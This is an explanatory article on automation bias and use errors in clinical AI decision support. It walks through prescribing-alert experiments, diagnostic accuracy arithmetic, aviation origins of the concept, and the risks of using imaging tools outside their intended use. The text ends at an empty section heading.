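# Errors in the implementation and use of AI diagnostic tools, including automation bias in clinical decision support

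## How a well-performing tool can still lead to clinical errors

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, when a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies and shows an alert if they conflict. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested what prescribers do when such alerts are missing or false in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017).

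Other tools read medical images. Sweden's MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or with the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, can do the more open-ended task of suggesting diagnoses from a written account of a patient. The results were less encouraging in a trial of this use that Sánchez describes, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

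So a hospital that measures only a tool's accuracy will not know how accurate clinicians are when they use it. The trial did not establish why the model's advantage was lost when clinicians used it. Its investigators suggested that clinicians may have prompted the model poorly, held to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions. All of these would be use errors, which arise from how people deploy, understand or act on a tool rather than from a wrong output by the model.

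### From input to action

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 70-year-old man comes to a clinic with palpitations. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and software interprets it.

A tool that usually performs well can give a wrong result when its input is poor or unfamiliar. A patient's tremor may blur an ECG tracing, and nobody repeats the recording. Another patient may have a pacemaker, though the maker never validated the software on patients with pacemakers. The clinic is then working outside the tool's intended use, which covers the patients, task, setting, user and role for which the maker designed and validated it. Unfamiliar input does not always cause a visible failure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable model that is given a case unlike its training data and still confidently predicts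 a low risk of cancer, which a busy clinician does not question.

In this case, the model wrongly outputs "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The clinic may have contributed to the model's error by choosing a setting that flags more tracings than its staff can review. The display shows the label in capitals above the tracing, with no note about the quality of the recording, so the doctor reads the conclusion before seeing the evidence. The doctor then interprets a suggestion as an established finding and prescribes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding, for a disease the man does not have.

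Verification means checking the tool's advice against independent evidence, such as the image, the record or a drug reference. Here, simply reading the tracing would have broken the sequence. Clinicians do not always make such checks. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted false computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10% of cases. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people are not consistently good at that job.

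### Terms for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a clinician misses a problem, such as a dangerous drug combination, because the tool did not flag it. In a commission error, the clinician follows the tool's incorrect advice, for example about an anticoagulant.

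Over-reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes a way of reaching them. A doctor who studies a tracing carefully and still agrees with the tool's false label has over-relied on it, but this isn't automation bias because the label did not replace the doctor's own search for evidence.

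*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* further divides automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, people follow the tool without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it, while in the strong form they know of that evidence and follow the tool anyway. Showing people the contrary evidence can therefore help prevent only the weak form.

### What the accuracy figures mean

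Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. A clinician, however, needs to know how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

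Predictive values depend on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10 in 1,000 patients have the disease. The tool flags 9 of those 10 patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Anyone who takes "90% accurate" to mean that nine in ten flags are correct will greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient has the disease.

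With a weaker tool, the absence of a flag may mean little. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites an evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations in which the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its flags were correct. These figures imply sepsis in roughly 65 of every 1,000 hospitalizations. The model would flag about 21 of the 65 and miss 44, while raising 159 false alarms. Among the 820 unflagged patients, 95% would be free of sepsis, only slightly more than the 93.5% among all patients.

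### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and a clinician is right in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail where the clinician fails than elsewhere. Multiplying the probabilities gives the number of cases in each cell.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
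| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If a clinician working alone would diagnose 800 of 1,000 cases correctly and an AI tool would diagnose 900 correctly, always accepting the tool's answer would halve the clinician's errors, from 200 to 100. But if both are wrong in only 20 cases, the other 80 errors are new, in patients the clinician would have diagnosed correctly alone. A clinician who could always tell which answer to trust would make only 20 errors.

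Doing better than always accepting the tool's answer is harder than it may appear. If every case is a yes-or-no question, the clinician and the tool disagree in 260 cases, and the tool is right in 180 of them, or 69%. A clinician who settled the disagreements by tossing a coin would get 850 cases right, fewer than by always accepting the tool's answer. To beat full deference, the clinician must settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly. How close they come to 980 depends on how often they switch to the tool's answer in the 180 cases where it is right, which researchers measure as relative AI reliance (RAIR), and how often they keep their own answer in the 80 where they are right, measured as relative self-reliance (RSR). Comparing answers does not reveal the 20 cases in which both are wrong, because their answers agree.

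Assuming that the tool and the clinician err independently simplifies the calculation, but it is probably false in practice, since a blurred scan is hard for everyone. If all 100 of the tool's errors were among the clinician's 200, a clinician who always deferred to the tool would make no new errors, but even one who always chose correctly between the two answers would get only 900 of the 1,000 cases right. If the errors never coincided, always deferring would create 100 new errors, and always choosing correctly would get every case right. A hospital therefore needs to know which cases its tool gets wrong as well as how many.

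BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. At those rates, clinicians would make 36 mistakes in 1,000 readings instead of 128, and up to 18 of the 36 would be due to the way they used the tool.

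### Origins in aviation research

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, studied what happened when computers took over more of the flight monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on part of that work, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew a simplified simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported their position at set points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check the aid against the screen at any time.

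The aided students gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but its own means work out to 59%.) The aid also issued six false directives. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

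The omission result is the stronger evidence, because both groups faced identical events. The unaided group received no false directives, so the commission count may include some ordinary slips. The participants were also students, not trained pilots with lives at stake. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding a crew member to share the monitoring reduced neither omission nor commission errors, which suggests that a second clinician may not prevent such errors in a hospital.

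Pilots and plant operators show a related failing called complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain that people have limited attention to divide among their tasks. When an automated task seems to run well, they shift their attention to competing manual tasks and miss a failure of the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias and complacency overlap because both involve misplaced attention, whether people give the tool's output too much weight or too little scrutiny.

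In their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. The single tasks were typically diagnostic ones in which checking the advice was complicated, so a radiologist reading one scan in a quiet room may still be at risk. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the mental load of the decision matters, and that multitasking is only one source of it. The evidence was patchy, though, and few of the studies had tested the effect statistically against a control group.

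### Why people defer

Clinicians trust a tool partly because of their experience with it, and one who has seen it give the right answer several hundred times has good reason to expect another. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes experiments in which people monitored automation worst when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Some less reliable systems kept people more alert. Improving a tool can therefore make its errors rarer but the remaining ones harder to catch.

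Confidence in one's own judgment reduces reliance on a tool. Goddard cites a study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which physicians diagnosing skin lesions changed their diagnosis 24% of the time when a support system disagreed with them. They were less likely to change it when they had felt sure. Inexperienced users tend to over-rely on these tools more, but some studies found that they also benefit most from them. Keeping novices away from a tool would therefore protect them from its errors but also deny them its benefits.

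Clinicians also defer to a tool because it saves effort. Goddard concedes that this shortcut is reasonable when the advice is reliable, and in the 1,000-case example, the clinician who always defers does better than the one who works alone. But habitual deference gives no protection when the tool fails, and those failures may cluster in one group of patients or one serious disease, a pattern that average performance conceals.

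A heavy workload adds to the temptation to accept a tool's output without checking it. AHRQ notes that hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, yet clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. In one aviation study that Goddard cites, people under time pressure searched for much less information and made much less accurate diagnoses. But in another experiment, people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the raw data more closely.

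The difficulty of checking may matter most for newer tools. A prescriber can look up a drug interaction, and a radiologist can inspect the region that an image reader has marked, but an LLM that proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose gives the physician nothing comparable to check. Sánchez suggests that checking the LLM's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently, which would help explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Conti and Romeo (2025) also reject excess trust as a sufficient cause, and add knowledge of AI, professional expertise and the complexity of the tool's explanations as factors.

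### How often it happens

The best-known estimate of how much wrong computer output increases clinicians' errors comes from a systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. From 13,821 papers they selected 74 studies, 30 of them in health care and 26 in aviation, but only four were similar enough to combine. In those four, clinicians who received wrong output made 231 errors in 427 decisions, compared with 172 in 407 for clinicians without it. The pooled risk of error was 26% higher with the wrong output (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Goddard's thesis describes the review in more detail.

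Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. This figure covers only cases in which the computer was wrong, not those in which it helped. The cases were also hard, since clinicians without support erred 42% of the time.

A more direct measure is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the tool. Four studies in the review reported rates of 6% to 11% of cases. In one, users changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 6% of consultations and did the opposite in 12%, a net gain of 6 percentage points. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong. These studies had no control group, so some of the changes might have happened without the tool.

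The pooled estimate comes from only four studies, three of which concerned ECG reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, which is hardly a test of diagnostic advice. The calculation also treats each decision as independent, although 30 physicians made 360 of the decisions in one study, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. Studies in the review seldom stated how reliable the tool was, so their rates are hard to apply to other tools.

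The search ended in January 2010, before today's image readers and LLMs. Sánchez searched up to August 2026 and found that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI still came from single studies or weakly designed studies. Sánchez did not combine this evidence into a newer figure.

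## The electronic prescribing experiment with missing and false drug alerts

Lyell and colleagues compared prescribing with and without decision support, and they planned the tool's failures in advance. Few earlier studies had done either. Their experiment was also the first to look for automation bias in drug alerts, one of the most common kinds of decision support that doctors encounter.

The participants were 120 students, with an average age of 24, in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Most would have had training in safe prescribing, but only seven reported any training in electronic prescribing, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair.

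### How the experiment worked

Each student worked through nine fictional cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Junior doctors do this kind of prescribing whenever they admit someone to a ward. One medicine on each list was so dangerous for that patient that a doctor should never prescribe it, and the others were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

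In three of the cases, the software correctly showed an alert only for the dangerous medicine. In another three, it showed no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the last three, it showed no alerts, and the students knew that the checking was switched off. Each set of three contained a short case with three medicines, a short case with an interruption, and a long case with eight medicines. The researchers randomized which case appeared under which condition, so that a difficult case would not always come with the same kind of alert. Because they scripted the alerts, the results concern how people respond to advice, whatever kind of software produces it.

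The researchers told the students to treat each case as a real patient, and warned them that the alerts, though "highly accurate", "occasionally have been incorrect". They told the students always to double-check against the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference built into the system, and to trust it over any alert that disagreed with it. Students could open the handbook from the alert, the medication chart or the order screen.

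In this experiment, an omission error meant prescribing the dangerous medicine without correcting it, and a commission error meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert. For comparison, the researchers counted how often students left out a safe medicine when there was no false alert.

### A case with the wrong alerts

In an illustrative case that is not from the experiment, a 68-year-old woman enters hospital with a chest infection. She already takes simvastatin for cholesterol and perindopril for blood pressure, and her medication list now also includes the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can raise the level of simvastatin in her blood enough to destroy muscle and damage the kidneys, so she should not take the two together. Perindopril is safe with both.

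The student enters simvastatin and then clarithromycin. A working system would show an alert, but nothing appears. When the student enters perindopril, a box opens with a false warning that perindopril interacts with simvastatin. The student can remove the medicine, or override the alert and type a reason. The box also has a link to the handbook's entry on perindopril.

A student who goes along with the software at every step removes the perindopril and prescribes the other two. The patient gets the dangerous pair, which is an omission error, and loses her blood pressure treatment, which is a commission error. A student who follows the link finds no such interaction in the entry and can override the alert. One participant in the real experiment gave that reason: "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information."

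Finding the real interaction took more initiative, because nothing on the screen directed the student to the entry on clarithromycin. Under the experiment's rules, a student who found the interaction was supposed to prescribe only one of the two interacting medicines.

### What the students prescribed

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors (dangerous medicine prescribed) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
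| Commission errors (safe medicine left out) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in nearly half the cases, even though they knew that no software was checking their orders. Correct alerts cut the rate to about one case in twelve, while incorrect alerts raised it to more than three in four. Lyell and colleagues report the increase over the rate without alerts as 28.7% more omission errors, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the increase was nearly 60%. It was statistically significant in the short, interrupted and long cases.

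This increase is the main evidence for automation bias. Students had the same information about the dangerous medicine whether the checking was switched off or had silently failed, but when it had failed, they had reason to think the software would warn them. But every case with a missing alert also had a false one, and a student who had just dealt with the false alert may have felt that the problem was solved. The 77.8% could therefore be higher than the rate for a missing alert alone, and the experiment had no condition that separated the effects of the missing and false alerts.

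The commission errors may be partly understandable. A student with only fair knowledge has reason to heed a warning from software described as highly accurate, and leaving out a medicine can look like the cautious choice. But the researchers had told the students to check, and the entry that contradicted the alert was one click away.

Students also overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine, which accounts for the 8.3%. They commonly explained that the patient needed treatment for the condition or was already taking the drug ("patient usual dose"). Clinicians in working hospitals routinely dismiss alerts, which is a larger problem with other causes.

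Drug interactions were only one of the four kinds of genuine error that students missed.

| Missed errors | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 57 | 7 | 116 |
| Wrong dose | 55 | 9 | 72 |
| Drug-drug interaction | 28 | 7 | 60 |
| Duplicated therapy | 19 | 5 | 29 |
| Total | 159 | 28 | 277 |

These counts come from 324, 338 and 356 cases respectively. The totals differ because Lyell and colleagues left out cases in which the planned interruption never appeared. Incorrect alerts roughly doubled the number of missed interactions and wrong drugs, while missed dosing errors rose by much less. Perhaps students expected the software to catch interactions and thought of doses as their own job, but the experiment did not test this explanation, and the researchers had not told them what the system checked.

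Students made 1,049 errors in total. Of these, 314 were unrelated to the planned errors or false alerts, and most of those were slips in copying orders from the list. Students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect alerts, which was 86.6% more than without alerts. This increase depends heavily on the experiment's design, since 229 of the 597 errors were safe medicines left out in cases where the researchers had planted a false alert.

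### Whether students checked less

The system logged every time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used this log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to test whether alerts changed how much students checked. They excluded the interrupted cases, which left 240 for each condition.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
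|---|---|---|---|
| Students opened the entry on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Omission errors when they opened it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Omission errors when they did not | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, students looked it up about a third as often as when the software was off. Correct alerts made little difference to how often students looked it up, probably because the alerts linked to the right entry, but they did reduce reading time. In cases where students opened at least one entry, they spent 34% of their time on the reference without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones.

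Less checking explains only part of the extra errors. Students missed about 77% of the dangerous medicines with incorrect alerts and 47% without alerts. If students with incorrect alerts had opened the right entry as often as they did without alerts (in 47.1% of cases), and their error rates when they did and didn't open it had stayed the same, they would still have missed about 65%. On that calculation, the drop in opened entries accounts for about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points. Using the error rates from the no-alert cases instead gives 7 points.

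Most of the other 18 points came from a higher error rate among students who did not open the entry. Without alerts, these students missed 57.5% of the errors, so they caught many from their own knowledge. With incorrect alerts, they missed 82.8%. They also seem to have thought less about what they already knew, which a log of opened pages cannot record.

The calculation assumes that students who looked things up were otherwise like those who did not. This is doubtful, since a careful student may both know more and check more. The researchers randomized the alerts, so the fall in checking is an effect of the alerts, but they did not randomize the checking. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. This is plausible, but the log alone is not enough to prove it. Checking habits also varied widely, with 34 students opening at least one entry in every case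 and 11 never opening any.

Students often made the error even after opening the right entry. Two of the researchers, one of them a pharmacist, had confirmed beforehand that the entries were clear enough to reveal each problem. Yet students who had opened the entry on an unflagged dangerous medicine prescribed it 45.9% of the time. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and one explanation is that people who trust the automation put less effort into processing what they read. However, students with no alerts also missed 35.4% of the errors after opening the entry, and automation cannot be the cause there. The 45.9% rate is based on only 37 cases with incorrect alerts, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

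Students checked false alerts more often, opening the entry on the wrongly flagged medicine in 48.9% of cases. This was presumably because the alert drew attention to the medicine and linked to its entry. Of those who opened the entry, 45.9% still left out the safe medicine, compared with 82.8% of those who did not. Both percentages happen to match those for missing alerts. An alert that warns of a danger may be more convincing than an entry that does not mention one, especially to students who doubt their own reading.

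For a hospital, the figures suggest that a link to the reference inside the alert helps prescribers check medicines the software has flagged, but not those it has not flagged.

### Mental load, interruptions and complexity

In *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018), Lyell and colleagues tested a common explanation of automation bias, that overloaded people hand part of their work to the machine. Contrary to this explanation, students who made omission errors experienced significantly lower mental load than students who avoided them. Mental load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who avoided them.

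Low load may reflect low effort, because a student who leaves the checking to the software has less to think about and finds the task easier. On that reading, the students who missed the errors were disengaged, not overwhelmed. However, the finding is a correlation, and some students may have found a case easy because they had not noticed that anything was wrong. It also does not mean that a heavy workload is harmless, since these students had no time limit and no other patients waiting.

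The interruptions had no clear effect either. While a student was reading drug information, the system interrupted once with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three facts. With incorrect alerts, interrupted and uninterrupted students had nearly identical omission error rates (79.3% and 79.2%). The commission error rate was 9.7 percentage points lower among interrupted students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the screen helped students recover, because half-finished orders were still visible when they returned. The dose calculation was also a different kind of interruption from being called away to a patient who has collapsed.

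Long cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information that might conflict, while short cases had three medicines and six such pieces. With incorrect alerts, students missed 75% of the errors in long cases and 79.2% in short ones, a difference chance could easily explain. Without alerts, they missed nearly half the errors in both. The only significant effect of length was that students without alerts left out safe medicines more often in long cases (12.5%) than in short ones (3.3%).

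This is puzzling because students found the long cases more demanding and spent a smaller share of their time on the reference in them, 19.5% compared with 33.6% in the short cases. Long cases took a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds and short ones 2 minutes 45 seconds. These figures roughly suggest that students spent about a minute reading the reference in either type of case, although the long cases had more than twice as many medicines to check. Perhaps even the short cases were hard enough to produce nearly the maximum automation bias, so the long ones could add little.

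The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points between incorrect alerts and no alerts, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects of interruptions or complexity. The results do show that automation bias in prescribing can occur without interruptions or a long list of medicines. A hospital may have good reasons to protect its prescribers from interruptions, but doing so is unlikely to eliminate automation bias.

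### How often alerts must be right

Since correct alerts prevent errors and missing ones add to them, there must be a point at which the two effects cancel out. Let *p* be the share of genuine errors that the software correctly flags. Students missed 8.3% of flagged errors and 77.8% of unflagged ones, so the expected percentage of missed errors is

8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) = 77.8 − 69.5*p*

Students without alerts missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines. Students with the software would miss the same share if it flagged about 41% of them (*p* = 28.7 / 69.5), and a smaller share if it flagged more. If it flagged 90%, they would miss about 15%. Calculated separately for each type of case, the break-even point is 47% for short cases, 41% for long ones and 34% for interrupted ones.

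The calculation assumes that people respond to a missing alert in the same way however reliable the software is. This is probably false, because people tend to monitor highly reliable automation less closely. But even if the students missed every unflagged error, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%. The conclusion that fairly mediocre alerts reduce omission errors therefore holds without this assumption, at least for prescribers like these students.

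The break-even threshold is much less robust to a change in the prescribers. An experienced doctor might miss far fewer errors unaided. If the unaided rate were 20% and the other two rates stayed the same, the software would have to flag about 83% of errors to break even. But such a doctor would also catch more of the unflagged errors, which would lower the threshold by an amount that can't be calculated from data on students. The formula also counts all errors equally, so software that caught common minor problems and missed rare lethal ones could pass the threshold and still do harm. The 77.8% rate comes from cases that also contained a false alert, so the rate for a missing alert alone may be lower.

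The formula also omits the harm from false alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 16 of them along with 50 safe ones. At the rates in the experiment, students would miss about 4 dangerous prescriptions, compared with 10 without alerts, but they would also leave out about 28 more safe medicines. Whether the alerts do more good than harm depends on the medicines. A missed dose of a vitamin matters little, but a patient who goes without an anticoagulant may have a stroke. The experiment could not measure these harms because no patient took or missed any of the drugs.

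A hospital could put its own figures into the calculation, but it would need to know how many errors its software fails to flag. Its alert records will not include that number, so someone would have to review a sample of prescriptions that triggered no alert, or enter test orders with known errors.

### What carries over to real prescribing

Walsh (2019), commenting on the experiment in *What happens when the robot makes a mistake*, called it clever and important but found it hard to tell whether qualified doctors in real settings would behave the same way. He also saw little evidence that telling clinicians to be vigilant works, and thought they might fairly complain of mixed messages when the same people recommend a tool and warn against trusting it. Walsh works for The BMJ, which sells a decision support tool. The experiment somewhat supports his doubt about warnings, because students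 who had been told always to double-check looked up the unflagged dangerous medicine in only 15.4% of cases. However, every group received the warning, so it may have helped a little.

The students' inexperience probably made them both more error-prone and more dependent on the alerts. The simulation could have shifted the results in either direction. Students may have been careless because mistakes had no consequences, but they also had no ward duties and could take as long as they liked.

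The failure rate was also artificial. The software failed in three of the six cases in which it was on, and any prescribing system that performed so badly would soon lose its users' trust. Students got no feedback on their answers, so many may not have noticed the failures. Those who noticed had reason to check more, and if they did, a rare failure in a trusted system could be harder to catch than the ones in the experiment. The rates of 77.8% and 64.3% apply when the software has failed, and they don't measure how often it fails. Lyell and colleagues warn against inferring from the experiment how common or how large the effect is in clinical practice.

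The comparison required artificial conditions because no hospital could ethically hide alerts about lethal prescriptions from doctors treating real patients. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues recommend simulation for this reason and because it gives researchers far more control than a clinical study does.

### A similar test with practising GPs

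Goddard ran an earlier experiment with 26 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK's National Health Service, who had an average of 16 years of clinical experience. Each GP wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional patients whose diagnoses were already settled. The GPs first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw advice from a simulated tool and could change their prescription. The advice was wrong for six of the 20 patients.

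On balance the tool helped, raising the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. GPs corrected a wrong prescription in 68 of the 520 cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 27. Of the 26 GPs, 15 made at least one harmful change.

Goddard calculates that GPs followed 17.3% of the wrong advice, by dividing the 27 harmful changes by all 156 pieces of wrong advice. But a change could be harmful only if the GP's first answer was right. Because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, the GPs' first answers were probably right about half the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. A harmful change was therefore possible in about 79 cases, and GPs made one in roughly 34% of them. By the same reasoning, the GP was wrong at first and the advice was right in about 180 cases, and GPs switched to the right answer in 38% of them. In the terms of the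 1,000-case example, the GPs' relative self-reliance (RSR) was about 66% and their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was about 38%.

These estimates suggest that GPs accepted right advice hardly more often than wrong advice. Goddard reached a similar conclusion because 28% of the GPs' changes were for the worse, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong. The estimates also show that under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. GPs rejected right advice that would have corrected their answer in about 112 cases, four times the number of harmful changes. A GP who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%, compared with the group's 58.3%, but would also have made every possible harmful change.

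The GPs' and students' tasks were too different for a comparison of their results, 34% and 64.3%, to show that experience protects prescribers from bad advice. The GPs had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the students saw alerts as they worked. To follow wrong advice, a GP had to replace one prescription with another, but a student only had to leave a medicine out. Goddard's design also could not measure the kind of omission errors the students made, because the tool gave advice on every patient.

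In Goddard's study, GPs with more years of experience changed their answers less often, counting changes both for better and for worse. They also made fewer harmful changes, but that difference was not statistically significant, and experience was not significantly related to accuracy before or after the advice. Experience may therefore make prescribers harder to persuade without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

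GPs were more likely to change an answer when they had felt less sure of it. Those who said afterwards that they trusted this tool changed more answers than those who did not, but trust in decision support in general made no difference. Even the four GPs who called the advice unreliable had each changed two to four prescriptions after reading it, and two of them had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

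The sample was small and self-selected. Goddard had calculated that the study needed 72 participants. The first round of recruitment, through personal contacts, produced one respondent, so Goddard dropped a planned test of time pressure. A mailing company then emailed about 3,000 GPs, but only 23 clicked through to the study. The scoring was also open to dispute. Three outside experts who marked a sample of 20 answers as right or wrong agreed 85% of the time. With only 27 harmful changes, a few disputed markings could noticeably change the estimate of how often GPs gave up a right answer.

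## Keeping a tool within its intended use

The students and GPs in the prescribing experiments used their software for its intended purpose, ordinary prescribing. In a hospital, staff can gradually start using a tool for a different job from the one their department bought it for. Its error rate may then rise even though the model is unchanged, and the accuracy figures in its documentation no longer apply to the patients it is used on.

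### Reading an intended-use statement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes an "indications for use" statement for almost every AI device it authorizes. An invented statement for software to detect bleeding in the brain might read: "For radiologists in hospital emergency departments, to prioritize non-contrast head CT scans of patients aged 18 and over. Every scan still requires a full reading." A department could breach any of these conditions without noticing.

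| Element | Limit in the invented statement | Hypothetical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 18 and over | The software analyzes a six-year-old's scan |
| Input | Non-contrast head CT | The patient has had an injection of contrast dye, which can look like blood |
| Task | Putting urgent scans first in the queue | A doctor treats an unflagged scan as free of bleeding |
| Setting | Emergency departments | An outpatient clinic, where bleeds are rare, starts using the software |
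| User | Radiologists | A junior doctor acts on a flag alone at night |
| Role | An addition to a full reading | The radiologist reads only the flagged scans in full |

Statements of intended use are often vague about patient age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 948 statements in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, and 565 (59.6%) did not mention age. Another 224 used only broad phrases such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and just 22 gave both a lower and an upper age limit in numbers.

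A department should not assume that a tool with no stated age limit can be used on everyone. It can check which patients were in the validation study, or ask the maker. Even a label that mentions children is weak evidence that the tool was validated on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 149 AI devices labeled for use in children. Makers had included children in the validation data for only 28 of these devices, had validated 22 on adults alone, and gave no information about the other 99.

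### What can go wrong outside the limits

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult imaging tools on children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. For detecting lung nodules, sensitivity was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. Results were worst in children aged two and under. Some of the studies shared patients, so their results are not fully independent, but the overall drop in performance is hard to doubt.

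Tools trained on adults can also raise false alarms in children. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), researchers trained models to recognize an enlarged heart on adult chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy children. Among those under 11, false positives were more common the younger the child was, perhaps because a healthy infant's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adult images did not solve the problem, so a department can't rely on a simple image adjustment to prevent these errors.

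Such a breach can happen by accident. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* (2026) describes how a hospital that treats both adults and children could run an adult bleed-detection tool on a child. This can happen if the hospital's network sends the software every head CT from the emergency department, including children's scans. Laborie and colleagues report that US radiologists warned in 2022 that adult triage tools could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their care.

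Using a triage tool to rule out disease changes the consequences of its errors, even if the number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the software flags 90 of those 100. If the software only sets the order in which scans are read, the other 10 patients wait their normal turn and a radiologist can still find the bleed. If a doctor sends home everyone without a flag, all 10 leave the hospital with a bleed.

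A tool's role can also change without anyone noticing. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Türkiye to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays. The doctors gave their own reading before seeing the software's. They missed a collapsed lung in 339 readings, and in 211 of these (62%) they chose to order a CT scan after seeing the software's mark. Nearly a third of all paired answers were logically inconsistent, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

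If a doctor in a busy department opens the marked image first, the software is no longer supplementing an independent reading, and the doctor may not search an unmarked image. The experiment cannot show how many collapsed lungs the doctor would miss, because every software result in it was correct.

### The same tool in a different setting

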